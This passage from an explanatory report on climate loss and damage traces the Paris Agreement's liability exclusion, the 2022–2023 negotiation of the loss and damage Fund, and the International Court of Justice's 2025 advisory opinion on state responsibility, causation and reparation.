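| Article 8 requires the source state to pay for the flood | Defeats it | Nothing would help, since the verbs are too weak in any case |
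| The source state never submitted the emissions plan that Article 4 requires | None | That this failure caused part of the damage |
| The source state neglected its duty under general law to prevent serious harm abroad | None | Lack of due diligence, and a causal link |

The third argument rests on customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. Paragraph 51 contains no express waiver of claims under customary law. The International Court of Justice has also said that a treaty rule and a customary rule on the same subject "retain a separate existence", so excluding a claim under the treaty does not by itself exclude a claim under custom.

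The text of 10 December would have protected "existing rights under international law", but the negotiators removed those words. Burkett thinks that the move to the decision and the change of wording may, on balance, be a win for the advocates of loss and damage. Her view is more persuasive than the inference a lawyer for the source state could draw, that the negotiators no longer wanted to protect such rights. The draft excluded liability from everything that parties did to enhance action and support on loss and damage, so it needed a safeguard for other rights. The final clause covers one article and does not affect those rights. Courts also use drafting history mainly to confirm a meaning, or when the text is unclear, and they do not readily conclude from a deletion that a state has surrendered a legal claim.

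It is unclear whether claimants could use Article 8 to support a claim under another body of law. Calliari and colleagues suggest that it could strengthen such a claim because it shows that states recognise the need to address loss and damage. The claimant would cite the article as evidence, not as the basis of the claim. A source state could reply that even this use makes Article 8 "involve" liability, and the wording supports either position.

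Governments could also replace paragraph 51 with a later decision. That would require consensus, so any country that had insisted on the paragraph could block the change.

### The broad and the narrow reading

On the broad reading, governments in Paris chose to deal with climate losses through a cooperative system that excluded liability, in place of the general law. The argument depends on *lex specialis*, the principle that a special rule applies over a general one when both cover the same matter. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reports that a number of states, including the United States, told the Court that the Paris Agreement or the climate treaties together essentially determined all their climate obligations. The position has some support in legal theory. *Towards State Responsibility in the ICJ Climate Change Advisory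 Opinion* notes that a UN report on the fragmentation of international law lists environmental law as a special regime.

On the narrow reading, the parties ruled out one article as a basis for claims and changed nothing else. Mace and Verheyen, two lawyers who specialise in the subject, state this view in the title of their 2016 article, *Loss, Damage and Responsibility after COP21: All Options Open for the Paris Agreement*. Burkett agrees, citing the customary rule against harming other states and the polluter-pays principle. Calliari and colleagues write that the compromise left other legal channels open. The Melanesian Spearhead Group, an organisation of Pacific states, told the Court that the Paris Agreement's non-compliance procedure is cooperative and does not displace the ordinary rules of state responsibility.

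The broad reading is weak mainly because a special rule normally displaces a general one only if the two conflict or if states clearly meant to replace the general rule. A recommendation to cooperate on early warning does not conflict with a duty to repair harm caused by negligence, since a government can do both. If the negotiators had meant to bar all claims for climate damage, they could have written that no party would bring any, but the island states would have refused. The narrow reading therefore fits the text better, and the Court rejected the *lex specialis* argument in 2025.

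Lees (2016) is more cautious in *Responsibility and liability for climate loss and damage after Paris*. She finds that the agreement largely continues the voluntary approach of Warsaw, but that excluding liability creates ambiguities alongside a separate article and a reference to differentiated responsibilities. The clause can even help those arguing for liability a little, because governments had no reason to deny that Article 8 created liability unless they thought someone might plausibly claim it did.

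The broad reading describes the politics more accurately. Burkett accepts that nothing in law prevents future talks on compensation, but she warns that reopening the subject could damage the trust that the compromise had built. A small island that sued a large donor would risk harming its relations with that donor, in addition to its legal costs.

### What the island states declared

Nine states attached statements on this point when they joined the agreement: the Philippines and the Pacific island states of the Cook Islands, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru, Niue, Solomon Islands, Tuvalu and Vanuatu. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reproduces the texts in its treaty database. The Marshall Islands and Nauru ratified on 22 April 2016, the day the agreement opened for signature, according to *Paris Agreement*, a record in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

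Six of the island states reuse the 1992 wording, which preserves rights under the law of state responsibility and general international law. Five of the six also expressly mention claims to compensation. The Marshall Islands and Vanuatu use shorter wording that preserves their rights under "any other laws". The Philippines refers directly to state responsibility for loss and damage.

These are interpretative declarations, in which a state sets out how it understands a treaty. They differ from reservations, which exempt a state from part of a treaty and which the Paris Agreement does not allow. Like the statements of 1992, they guard against the argument that a state waived its claims by joining, and they do not bind anyone else. They give a court evidence that the parties did not all share the broad reading, but they cannot create a right to compensation.

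These nine declarations also don't give any court the authority to hear a case. A declaration can do that if it accepts the climate convention's formal means of settling disputes, the International Court of Justice and arbitration. Such an acceptance has legal effect because the convention expressly provides for it. The Netherlands, for example, accepted both means towards any party that accepts one or both of them. None of the nine Paris declarations includes such an acceptance.

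Only Nauru named Article 8 and paragraph 51 in its declaration, stating that they "in no way" limit parties' ability to raise, discuss or address liability and compensation, now or in the future. This protects Nauru's position in negotiations as well as in court, so it could keep asking for compensation at every climate conference.

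## How the fund was agreed, 2016 to 2023

The Paris clause ruled out Article 8 as a basis for compensation, but developing countries still asked for money. For some years they mostly got studies and meetings, which are listed in a footnote to the UNFCCC's *Funding arrangements for responding to loss and damage*, the 2022 decision that created the Fund. They include a 2016 forum on financial instruments, the Suva expert dialogue, and a 2019 technical paper on sources of support.

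At the Madrid conference in 2019, the parties created the Santiago Network, which connects vulnerable countries with organisations and experts that can give technical help. A government might use it to find specialists who measure coastal erosion, but the network has no money to move a village inland. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–20 November 2022* (2022), negotiators were still arguing in late 2022 over whether the network needed its own advisory board and who could apply for help. They eventually gave it a board and a secretariat.

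At Glasgow in 2021, the G77 and China asked for a finance facility for loss and damage. The United States, the European Union and others refused. The parties instead agreed to hold yearly discussions about funding until June 2024, called the Glasgow Dialogue. The exclusion clause was already six years old, so protection from liability was not enough to make rich countries accept a fund.

Before and during the next conference, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, New Zealand and Scotland pledged money for loss and damage anyway. European countries promised more than $300 million, most of it for a new disaster insurance programme, and the United States promised $24 million for the same purpose.

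### Pakistan's floods and the fight over the agenda

In 2022, floods covered a third of Pakistan. Dhingra writes in *Evading Climate Liability* that the floods displaced nearly 8 million people and caused $16.3 billion in loss and damage. RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public broadcaster, put the cost at $30 billion and compared it with the €60 million the European Union had offered for loss and damage. On either figure, the offer would have covered less than half a percent of the damage in Pakistan alone.

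Pakistan also chaired the G77 that year, so a government with fresh losses spoke for the whole bloc at the November conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt. The group proposed an agenda item on "funding arrangements for addressing loss and damage". Carbon Brief's *COP27* describes an "agenda fight" of more than 48 hours to get the item accepted. The secretariat issued the final agenda only on opening day.

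The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-seventh session* records the understanding on which the agenda included loss and damage funding. Sameh Shoukry, the Egyptian foreign minister who presided, told the parties that the outcomes would rest on cooperation and facilitation and "would not involve liability or compensation". The talks would aim for a decision by 2024 at the latest.

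The Earth Negotiations Bulletin places this assurance in a footnote to the agenda, but the official report shows that the president gave it in a statement. The footnote contained a different safeguard, that the item and its outcomes were "without prejudice to the consideration of similar issues in the future". Dhingra objects that such footnotes make it hard to hold former colonial powers to account. But the wording also helps the claimants, because they can raise compensation again without being told that they settled the matter in 2022.

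### What the European Union and the United States asked for

Once the item was on the agenda, developing countries wanted that conference to agree to a fund. Most developed countries preferred to use existing institutions, perhaps by opening a "window" for loss and damage in one of the climate funds. The Biden administration wanted to assess first whether a new source of money was necessary.

The European Union moved first. On the second Thursday its climate chief, Frans Timmermans, offered to create a fund immediately and work out the details over the following year. Bloomberg's *EU Tries to Break COP27 Deadlock With Offer on Loss and Damage* (2022) lists what he wanted in exchange:

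- The fund would serve the most vulnerable countries.
- It would have a "broad funder base" reflecting countries' wealth in 2022, not 1992. In practice this meant that large emitters such as China should pay.
- All countries would commit to a peak in global emissions before 2025.
- They would phase down all fossil fuels, where the Glasgow text had mentioned only coal.

According to IDDRI, a French policy institute, critics accused the EU of trying to split the developing countries' coalition, because its offer would have favoured some members of the G77 and made others pay. The coalition stayed together, and on the Saturday Timmermans threatened to walk out over the weak text on emissions. The parties adopted the fund on Sunday 20 November without the emissions peak or the wider phase-down. The EU got two phrases it could use later. The fund would assist developing countries "that are particularly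 vulnerable", and the committee designing it would consider "identifying and expanding sources of funding".

The EU's offer left the United States as the main opponent, and within about a day it agreed to the fund, with conditions on the kind of money involved. Before the conference, John Kerry, by then the US climate envoy, had ruled out any legal structure tied to compensation or liability. Scientific American's *COP27 Summit Yields ‘Historic Win’ for Climate Reparations* reports that he afterwards welcomed the fund as one of many avenues for "voluntary funding" and called for a larger donor base. The deal needed no approval from Congress, where a senior Republican senator was already calling the fund a "green slush fund".

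In the decision, the parties acknowledged an "urgent and immediate need" for new and adequate money, but did not say who had to provide it. The G77 & China's draft of 15 November, *Matters Related to Funding Arrangements for Responding to Loss and Damage* (2022), had opened with the principles of equity and of common but differentiated responsibilities, which developing countries cite when they argue that rich countries must pay. The final text mentions neither principle and does not use the words "liability" or "compensation". The parties merely "recall" paragraph 7(b) of the conference report, which contains Shoukry's assurance.

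Several pressures together seem to have moved developed countries from refusing a fund to agreeing to one within a year. Pakistan's losses were visible, and its diplomats led the bloc. Developed countries had also missed their target of $100 billion a year in climate finance, which made it harder for them to tell poorer countries to rely on existing channels. The assurance on liability got the item onto the agenda but did not change the US position, which shifted only after the EU's did.

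### The design committee of 2023

The parties left the details of the fund to a Transitional Committee with 10 members from developed countries and 14 from developing ones. Outi Honkatukia of Finland and Richard Sherman of South Africa co-chaired the committee, which had to adopt its recommendations by consensus before the Dubai conference a year later.

The fourth meeting, in Aswan in October 2023, was supposed to be the last, but it ended without agreement. Sherman said, "We have, to a large extent, failed you" (quoted in Sengupta and Goswami, 2023, *Pay attention to what's happening with the Loss & Damage Fund*). The committee met again in Abu Dhabi on 3 and 4 November, where the chairs presented a "take it or leave it" package.

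### The World Bank as host

The United States and the European Union wanted the World Bank to host the Fund, but the G77 and China wanted an independent body under the climate convention. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2023), they objected to the Bank because it mostly lends, and many developing countries already have too much debt. They also doubted that it could pay out quickly after a disaster, and objected that the United States is its largest shareholder.

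The Bank's hosting fee is 17 percent of the cost of running the secretariat. A group that follows the talks estimated the fee at 1 to 2 percent of the Fund's money. Diann Black-Layne, who represented the small island states on the committee, called it "highway robbery", but the objections about control and speed were more serious.

After Aswan, developing countries accepted the Bank as interim host, which they called a "huge concession". Under the final text, the Bank hosts the Fund for four years as a financial intermediary fund, which means the Bank holds the money and a separate board decides how to spend it. The parties attached eleven conditions, including that the Fund's own rules override the Bank's policies where the two differ, that all developing countries can apply directly, and that states that are not members of the Bank have access without needing its permission for each request.

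Climate Analytics' *Safeguards and exit points for the World Bank* (2023) identifies three points at which the Fund could leave:

1. If the Bank did not confirm within six months of the Dubai conference that it could meet the conditions, the Board would look for another host country.
2. If the Board found that the hosting documents did not satisfy the conditions, the climate conference would make the Fund a stand-alone institution or take some other course.
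3. If an independent assessment after four years shows that the Bank has not met them, the conference faces the same choice.

The conference decides by consensus at the second and third points, so a government that prefers the Bank could delay a move away from it. Laura Schäfer of the NGO Germanwatch told Carbon Brief that there was no exit strategy if the Bank performs well. She is right about the text, under which the parties will then invite the Bank to continue.

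### Who pays

The G77 and China argued that developed countries' existing duty to provide climate finance extended to the "full costs incurred" by developing countries, including loss and damage. However, the Paris Agreement's finance article covers only mitigation and adaptation. The group wanted mainly grants from developed countries.

The United States rejected any text that implied an obligation. Together with European governments, it also wanted China and the Gulf states to contribute. A British minister complained about "outdated categories from decades ago". Saudi Arabia replied that those with clear obligations should "own up to them" instead of passing them to others. Some proposals would have avoided classifying countries altogether. Switzerland, for example, suggested levies based on the polluter-pays principle, such as national carbon taxes, according to African Arguments' *Who,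 what, where?* (2023).

The committee's compromise, which the parties later adopted unchanged in Dubai, depends on its verbs:

| Contributor | Verb | What the parties ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | "Urge" | "To continue to provide support" for activities to address loss and damage |
| Other countries | "Encourage" | The same kind of support, "on a voluntary basis" |
| Anyone, with developed countries "continuing to take the lead" | "Invite" | Money to start the Fund |

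"Urge" is one of the stronger verbs in UN drafting, but it is not binding. The paragraph that uses it covers loss and damage work in general, so a government could respond by paying for relief flights and give the Fund nothing. The sentence about the Fund itself is only an invitation to contribute.

Christina Chan, the US member, objected even to this. Bomzan (2023), in *Loss and Damage Fund outcome adopted by Transitional Committee*, describes the argument on the final evening. Honkatukia first restored two missing commas around "on a voluntary basis". Without the commas, the phrase applied most naturally to the countries the parties "encourage", and restoring them meant it could also cover developed countries. Chan wanted a footnote stating that it did. Other members refused because they had their own objections and feared that one change would reopen everything.

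Honkatukia then told the meeting that "all funding to the Fund is voluntary". As in Sharm el-Sheikh, the chair stated orally something the parties had not agreed to put in the text. She asked Chan repeatedly whether the United States was blocking consensus, heard no objection at the end, and declared the package adopted. After the meeting closed, Chan said the package was "not a consensus document". The State Department later accepted it, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Compromise Transitional Committee Outcome Falls Short of Expectations and Climate Justice*.

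That morning, developing countries had asked for four things: recognition that they were already spending more than $100 billion a year on loss and damage, a reference to the scale of the need, wording on finance from the Glasgow text, and a footnote saying that the text does not prejudice anyone's position in other negotiations. Bomzan reports that they got only the footnote. It appears in both the paragraph that urges developed countries to give support and the rule on where the Fund's money may come from.

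### Who may receive money

EU members of the committee suggested limiting the Fund to the least developed countries, small island states and others that met specific criteria. The G77 and China insisted on access for every developing country that is particularly vulnerable. Sherry Rehman, Pakistan's former climate minister, pointed out that narrower rules might exclude middle-income countries such as Pakistan and Libya, both of which had suffered disastrous floods.

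Under the final text, "developing countries that are particularly vulnerable" to climate change are eligible, but the parties did not define the phrase or list the countries. The Board must design a system for dividing the money. The system must include a minimum percentage for the least developed countries and small island states, which the parties did not specify, and guard against concentrating support in one country or region. Pakistan can therefore apply, but it competes with countries that have a reserved share.

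### Board seats

The loss and damage fund's Board has 26 members, 12 from developed countries and 14 from developing ones. Of the developing countries' seats, Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean have three each, small island states and the least developed countries have two each, and one goes to a developing country outside these groups. Developing countries had a larger majority on the design committee, where they held 14 seats to 10. The Green Climate Fund, which some saw as the model, has a board of 24 split equally between developed and developing countries.

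The voting rule limits the power of the developing countries' majority on the Board. The Board decides by consensus or, if that fails, by four-fifths of the members present and voting. When all 26 members vote, a decision needs 21 votes, so the 14 developing-country members need at least seven of the other 12, and any six members can block a decision. The rule protects donors from losing control of the money, but it also stops them from imposing conditions on their own.

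### The size and scope of the Fund

In September 2023 the developing-country members asked for at least $100 billion a year by 2030. They cited an expert group that put the possible cost of coping with disasters and rebuilding at $150 to $300 billion a year. The United States and the European Union proposed no figure. When a draft included the $100 billion in square brackets, which mark text the parties have not agreed, Chan said the subject was "not part of our mandate". The committee removed every reference to scale. Donors will hold a funding round every four years, without a target.

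Developing countries also wanted the Fund to cover whatever existing institutions missed, while developed countries wanted a narrower role. The final wording directs the Fund to "priority gaps". The Fund has a broad range of tasks but no set budget. It can supplement humanitarian aid after a disaster, pay for reconstruction, and support responses to slow changes such as sea-level rise.

### The Dubai decision

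The committee also disagreed about liability. Developing-country members challenged a line in the Aswan draft saying that the Fund does not involve liability or compensation. Chan called it "absolutely unacceptable" that anyone considered the question open, because the assurance had been part of the deal in Sharm el-Sheikh. She said she saw no way to agree on the Fund without the line.

The parties kept the line when they adopted the package on 30 November 2023, at the opening plenary in Dubai. In the preamble, reproduced in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-eighth session* (2024), they recall their understanding that the funding arrangements, including the Fund, "are based on cooperation and facilitation and do not involve liability or compensation". They presented this understanding as their own, whereas in 2022 they had only cited the president's words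 by paragraph number.

The sentence covers only the Fund and the other funding arrangements. As in the Paris clause, the parties did not write that a country that accepts the money gives up its claims under general international law.

The Fund's rules are in an annex called the governing instrument. Suppose the flooded state from the earlier example, with $1 billion of damage, applies for help. It can ask for money to go straight into its national budget, and its communities may be able to apply for small grants. The Fund can offer grants or very cheap loans. When the Board divides the money, it must consider the country's needs and capacity to respond, the estimated cost of rebuilding, and how much support the same region has already received. The flooded state is eligible but not entitled to any particular sum, so the Board could give it $50 million or nothing.

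Dhingra had worried that applicants might have to prove that climate change caused their losses. Scientists could not attribute food shortages in West Africa in 2022 to climate change, partly because the region had too few weather stations. The instrument does not require such proof. It directs the Board to use the best available data and recognises that some countries have little. Zoha Shawoo of the Stockholm Environment Institute told Carbon Brief that neither side would want a formal test, since developed countries might not want to be found responsible for particular losses and developing countries would bear the burden of proof.

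Twenty countries and the European Commission offered $792 million for loss and damage, including $661 million for the Fund. The United Arab Emirates, the host, pledged $100 million, according to Zawya's *COP28 President addresses historic first board meeting*. It counts as a developing country in the climate talks, so developed countries got a contribution from the Gulf, though a voluntary one. ECPA's *COP28 puts loss and damage fund into operation* lists the other early pledges as $51 million from the United Kingdom, $17.5 million from the United States and $10 million from Japan. The $661 million was about 0.7% of the $100 billion a year that developing countries had requested.

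| Issue | What the claimants gained | What they conceded | What the parties left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to money | A dedicated fund for loss and damage | Any entitlement to a payment | How much a country can expect after a disaster |
| Liability | No waiver of claims outside the Fund | A statement that the Fund involves no liability or compensation | Whether such claims could succeed |
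| Contributors | A stronger verb for developed countries | A duty to pay, or a formula for sharing the cost | Whether China and other emerging economies will contribute |
| Recipients | Access beyond the poorest countries and small islands | Automatic access for every developing country | Who counts as "particularly vulnerable", and the size of the reserved share |
| Host | A separate secretariat and eleven conditions on the Bank | An independent institution from the start | Where the Fund goes after four years |
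| Board | 14 of 26 seats | The power to decide without developed countries | How the Board determines that consensus has failed |
| Size | A funding round every four years | The minimum of $100 billion a year | Any target at all |

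## The International Court of Justice opinion of 2025

In Dubai, governments agreed that the Fund involved no liability, but they did not settle whether a harmed country could still claim compensation outside it. That question was already before the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court.

### How the question reached the Court

In 2019, 27 students in an environmental law class at the University of the South Pacific wrote to the governments of the Pacific Islands Forum, asking them to seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. An advisory opinion is a statement of the law that the Court gives when a UN body requests one. The students were frustrated that states were doing less than they had promised in climate treaties. They founded an organisation, Pacific Island Students Fighting Climate Change, and Vanuatu took up their campaign in September 2021. The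 UN General Assembly adopted the request by consensus in March 2023, with 132 states as co-sponsors.

The General Assembly was a better place to request the opinion than a climate conference. It can decide by majority, so a large emitter could not have blocked the request just by objecting.

The Assembly put two questions to the Court:

- Question (a) asked what obligations states have under international law to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, for the benefit of other states and of present and future generations.
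- Question (b) asked what "legal consequences" follow when states have caused significant harm to the climate through their acts and omissions. It distinguished consequences towards other states, especially small islands, from consequences towards "peoples and individuals".

IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) describes the participation as record-breaking. Ninety-nine states submitted written statements, spoke at the hearings or did both. ICLRC's *Review of States' Positions Within Advisory Proceedings on Climate* (2025) counts 96 states and 12 international organisations that appeared before the Court, including Barbados, Nepal and Samoa, which appeared for the first time. The hearings took ten days in December 2024. A week before they began, the judges met authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, to go through the main findings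 of its reports.

Fourteen judges delivered a unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025. It has 457 numbered paragraphs in the version that the United Nations published.

### Whether the climate treaties displace general law

The United States and other large emitters argued that the climate treaties were the only law on the subject. They described the treaties as careful compromises that other rules could not override or alter (paragraph 163). They also argued that the Paris Agreement let each government decide how far to cut emissions. If the Court had accepted both arguments, a harmed country would have had almost nothing to sue over, because the only applicable law would have required very little.

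Vanuatu, other vulnerable states and most of the remaining participants replied that the treaties were one part of a larger body of law that included human rights law, the law of the sea and the customary duty to prevent harm. The General Assembly had named all three in its request. Vanuatu argued that the large emitters' conduct was in principle inconsistent with obligations from several of these sources. More than 45 African states and the African Union took part, and according to Verfassungsblog they stressed high emitters' responsibility for their historical emissions.

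The Court sided with the majority. It applied the usual test for *lex specialis*, which requires a conflict between the rules or an intention to exclude the general ones (paragraph 167). It found no conflict, and noted that the preambles of the climate convention and the Paris Agreement refer to other rules (168). It also found no intention to exclude the general rules, since the governments knew them when they negotiated and "could have expressed a possible intention to displace other rules" (170).

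The exclusion clause supports this answer, because the Paris negotiators did write an exclusion and limited it to one article.

Foster, in *Reading International Law Harmoniously*, expects the ruling to leave much less room for *lex specialis* arguments. According to Just Security, the opposite ruling would have "deeply set back" climate justice movements and undermined recent decisions by other courts.

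The Court also rejected the second argument, about freedom to set targets. Governments "do not enjoy unfettered discretion" over their national emission plans under the Paris Agreement, and each must do its utmost to make its plan as ambitious as possible (270).

The opinion does give large emitters some protection. A state that complies with the climate treaties fully and in good faith has probably also met most of its customary duties, though not necessarily all of them (314). A state outside the treaties can meet those duties by cooperating to an equivalent degree, but if it does not, it carries "the full burden" of showing that its policies are lawful (315). Leaving the Paris Agreement, as the United States has done, therefore does not free a government from the duty to prevent harm, and makes it harder for that government to prove that it has complied.

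### Article 8 and the exclusion clause

The Court still had to decide whether the ordinary rules on reparation applied when a state broke one of these duties. States can agree on a different remedy for breaching a duty without changing the duty itself. Two countries might agree, for example, that a breach of their fishing treaty will lead only to consultations. Some participants argued that the Paris Agreement had replaced the ordinary remedies for climate change, citing Article 8, the committee that oversees compliance, and the climate convention's dispute settlement procedure (413).

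The Court found that the compliance committee cannot settle disputes or order remedies (416), and that the dispute procedure contains no special rules on responsibility (417). On Article 8 it reasoned in three steps (414 and 415):

1. The article encourages states to deal with loss and damage "on a cooperative and facilitative basis". It does not address liability or compensation.
2. The exclusion clause of the 2015 Paris decision confirms this reading, because the parties stated there that Article 8 provides no basis for either.
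3. An article that does not deal with liability contains no special rule on liability, so the general rules continue to apply.

Developed countries had insisted in Paris that Article 8 did not concern liability. The Court accepted this and concluded that the article therefore did not replace the law of state responsibility. As a result, the exclusion clause did not protect large emitters from claims based on other law.

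The Court also cited the Fund, but this part of its reasoning is less convincing. The Fund's rules say it provides "complementary and additional support", and the Court took this as confirmation that the parties did not intend contributions to be based on state responsibility. But support that supplements other funding can still be compensation. The Dubai preamble, in which the parties say that the Fund does not involve liability or compensation, would have supported the same conclusion more directly.

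Island states made declarations when they joined the treaties, and IISD's *Summary report, 2–13 December 2024* (2024) lists these among the subjects judges asked participants about at the hearings. In paragraph 419 the Court held that the declarations support the view that the treaties leave the general law of responsibility in place, and it found further support in most of the participants' replies. It concluded that the general rules govern responsibility for breaches of the climate treaties, including in relation to loss and damage (paragraph 420).

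The opinion settles the dispute between the broad and narrow readings of the Paris clause, as far as an advisory opinion can. The Court did not say how the Fund relates to litigation, for example whether a payment from the Fund should reduce the compensation a source state owes for the same flood.

The opinion also does little to help recipients get more money into the Fund. The Court confirmed that developed countries have a binding duty to finance mitigation and adaptation at a level that allows the parties to reach the Agreement's goals (264 and 265). It did not extend that duty to loss and damage, which the treaty's finance article does not mention. A claimant could try to invoke the separate duty to cooperate, which the Court called "a legal obligation" and not a matter of choice (308). But the Court left states free to choose how they cooperate, as long as they act in good faith and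 with due diligence (262).

### The duty to prevent significant harm

The customary duty to prevent harm grew out of disputes between neighbouring states. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, the United States complained about fumes from a smelter in Canada. The tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause serious injury by fumes in another state (272).

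Some participants wanted to limit the duty to cases of this kind, in which harm crosses a border directly. They argued that climate change is different because it is global and cumulative (133). The Court responded by citing its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, where it had said that states must also respect the environment of areas "beyond national control" (134). It added that the duty covers harm from many acts in combination, even when any one state's share of responsibility is difficult to identify (276).

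This extends the older cases considerably. A smelter has one owner and a limited number of victims downwind, whereas every country emits greenhouse gases and is affected by them. But without this extension, a state would have to stop one factory from poisoning a neighbour's fields yet have no duty to limit its part in a much larger harm to everyone, which is hard to defend.

The standard is due diligence, which the Court called "stringent" for climate change because the science has established the risk beyond dispute (137 and 138).

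| Element | What a state must do | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Adopt rules aimed at deep, rapid and sustained emission cuts, and enforce them against public and private operators | 281–282 |
| Science | Seek out information on how likely and how serious the harm is; stronger evidence raises the standard | 283–284 |
| International standards | Take account of current standards, including non-binding ones and some climate conference decisions | 287–288 |
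| Capability | Do more if it is richer and better equipped, and more again as it develops | 290–292 |
| Precaution | Act on plausible signs of serious risk without waiting for full certainty | 293–294 |
| Assessment | Study the climate effects of particularly significant projects before they go ahead | 295–298 |
| Consultation | Notify and consult other states when a planned activity significantly affects collective efforts | 299 |

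A court would have to judge case by case whether a state met this standard, so some breaches would be much easier to prove than others. If a government approves a large coal mine without any study of its emissions, the missing study is a plain breach, and the Court lists such a failure among possible wrongful acts (444). It would be much harder to show how much damage the missing study caused. The general failure to cut emissions is more clearly connected to the damage, but the government can argue at length about what it could reasonably have done.

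### Companies and their governments

Private companies emit much of the carbon dioxide in question, and some participants argued that a state is not responsible for what companies do. The Court replied that a state has its own duty to regulate them. If it fails to take the necessary measures to limit their emissions, it is responsible for its own failure, and the claimant does not have to show the company acted on the state's behalf (428).

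The Court said that a state may commit a wrongful act if it fails to take appropriate action on emissions, including through fossil fuel production, consumption, exploration licences or subsidies (427). Most participants who answered a judge's question on the subject had agreed that states' duties cover production as well as consumption (94). So a country that exports most of its oil cannot assume that only its customers are responsible for the emissions.

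The rule applies only to states, and a state breaks it only by being careless. If a state regulates its industry well and a company evades the regulations, the state has not necessarily broken its duty, and the company owes the foreign victim nothing under this part of the law. Under the International Law Commission's 2006 draft principles, by contrast, the operator pays first, and the victim does not have to prove fault.

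### Duties owed to all states

The Court described the duties to protect the climate system as obligations *erga omnes*, which means a state owes them to the international community as a whole (440). Any state may therefore object to a breach of the customary duty, even if it has suffered no damage. Any other party to a climate treaty may likewise object to a breach of the duties under that treaty (442).

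States that have suffered no injury have fewer remedies. They can demand that the wrongdoer stop the breach and promise not to repeat it. They can also demand reparation, but only on behalf of the injured state or the people harmed (443).

Under the Court's reasoning, if a small island is afraid of offending a donor, a richer country that does not depend on that donor's aid could bring the case and ask for compensation to go to the island. It is uncertain whether any government would take on that expense for another country's benefit.

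### Responsibility where many states contribute

Every state has contributed to climate change, so each large emitter could blame the others. The Court accepted that this makes it harder to establish what one state's breach has caused (430), but not that it makes a claim impossible. Scientists can calculate each state's total contribution from current and historical emissions (429), and an injured state may bring a claim against any state that has committed a wrongful act without suing the rest (431).

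The Court's main precedent was its 2022 decision on how much Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for an armed conflict in which several forces had caused damage. It noted then that a court may sometimes have to allocate responsibility for part of an injury among those who contributed to it. In the climate opinion, the Court said that this observation was of "general import" (430).

The Court did not say how to allocate shares among the wrongdoing states. It also left unclear whether a claimant could ever recover the whole loss from one of them, which would then have to seek contributions from the others. Its choice of precedent suggests that each state would normally pay a share.

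### The two steps of causation

A claimant can win a finding of breach without proving damage, because a state is responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not" (433). The claimant needs to prove causation only if it seeks reparation.

Participants disagreed sharply over how hard this should be. Some said that climate change is too diffuse for anyone to establish causation, while others wanted the Court to presume it. The Court rejected both positions (435). It kept its existing test, the "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus", and described it as flexible enough for climate cases (436). It then divided the test into two steps (437):

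- *From emissions to the event.* The claimant must show that human-caused climate change contributed to a particular event or trend, such as a flood or a rising sea. Science can often answer this.
- *From one state's conduct to the loss.* The claimant must show how far a particular state or group of states caused the damage. A court has to decide this on the facts of each claim.

In the hypothetical flood above, the claimant passes the first step for $400 million of the $1 billion in damage, and the source state's share of emissions corresponds to $20 million. But the Court stressed that the wrongful act is the breach of a duty, not the emissions themselves (427). Suppose that proper regulation would have prevented a quarter of the source state's emissions. On a simple proportional calculation, the breach accounts for $5 million, or 0.5% of the total damage.

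The claimant would have to defend each of these numbers. The quarter would probably be the hardest to defend, because it depends on what would have happened under a law that the source state never passed. The Court conceded that the causal link is "more tenuous" for climate change than for local pollution (438). It said only that a link can be proved, and gave no example of evidence that would be enough for the second step.

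### Reparation and compensation

The Court described "the entire panoply of legal consequences" that the law of state responsibility provides for a claimant who passes both steps (445). Some do not involve money. The responsible state must continue to perform the duty it broke, so a court could order a government with an inadequate emission plan to adopt a proper one (446). The state may also have to revoke the laws or administrative measures that make up the breach (447).

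If there is damage, the state owes full reparation, which should as far as possible "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act" (450). The Court adapted the usual forms to climate change:

- *Restitution* is often impossible, since nobody can put back a melted glacier. It could still mean rebuilding damaged infrastructure or restoring ecosystems and biodiversity (451).
- *Compensation* can cover damage to the environment in its own right, as well as the injured state's expenses (453).
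- *Satisfaction* could include a programme to educate society about climate change, as well as an apology (455).

The Court expected compensation to be difficult to calculate. Where the evidence shows damage but not its exact extent, a court may exceptionally award a "global sum", a single overall figure within the range the evidence supports (454). This helps a poor country with incomplete records, but it does not guarantee a generous award. In the case against Uganda, the Congo claimed more than $11 billion, and the Court awarded $325 million.

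The Court gave small islands no special status on remedies. Particularly vulnerable states are "in principle entitled to the same remedies as other injured States" (109). Their vulnerability can still indirectly affect the amount of compensation, because they may have lost more.

Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere reported in *ICJ* (2025) that people harmed by climate change "may be entitled" to reparations. The Court confirmed that the legal route exists and listed what a claimant has to prove, but it did not find that any country had proved it.

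### What the Court left open

The Court did not name a responsible state or assess anyone's damage. It said that such findings require a case about particular facts (106 and 108), and it did not say how much compensation any state or group of states should pay (452).

The Court also did not decide when the duty to prevent climate harm began. Participants disagreed about this and about when governments knew enough about the science, and the Court left both matters to future cases (97 and 423). A great deal of money depends on the answer. The IPCC estimates that 58 percent of all human emissions up to 2019 occurred before 1990 (149). If the duty began only around 1990, more than half of the emissions would fall outside it, and the countries that industrialised first would benefit most.

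The opinion also leaves open whether a state owes anything when its emissions cause damage but it has broken no rule. Some participants wanted the Court to consider this, but it read question (b) as limited to wrongful acts and did not answer (105). The Court held that the "polluter pays" principle does not apply directly between states unless a treaty provides for it, although it accepted that forms of strict liability may be developing (160). A country harmed by emissions that due diligence allowed therefore gained nothing from the opinion and still needs a treaty, an insurance policy or a donor to be compensated.

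The Court gave a similarly limited answer on claims brought by individuals. Whether an individual can hold a foreign state responsible depends on the particular treaty involved, not on the general rules of responsibility (111).

### An advisory opinion and the need for consent

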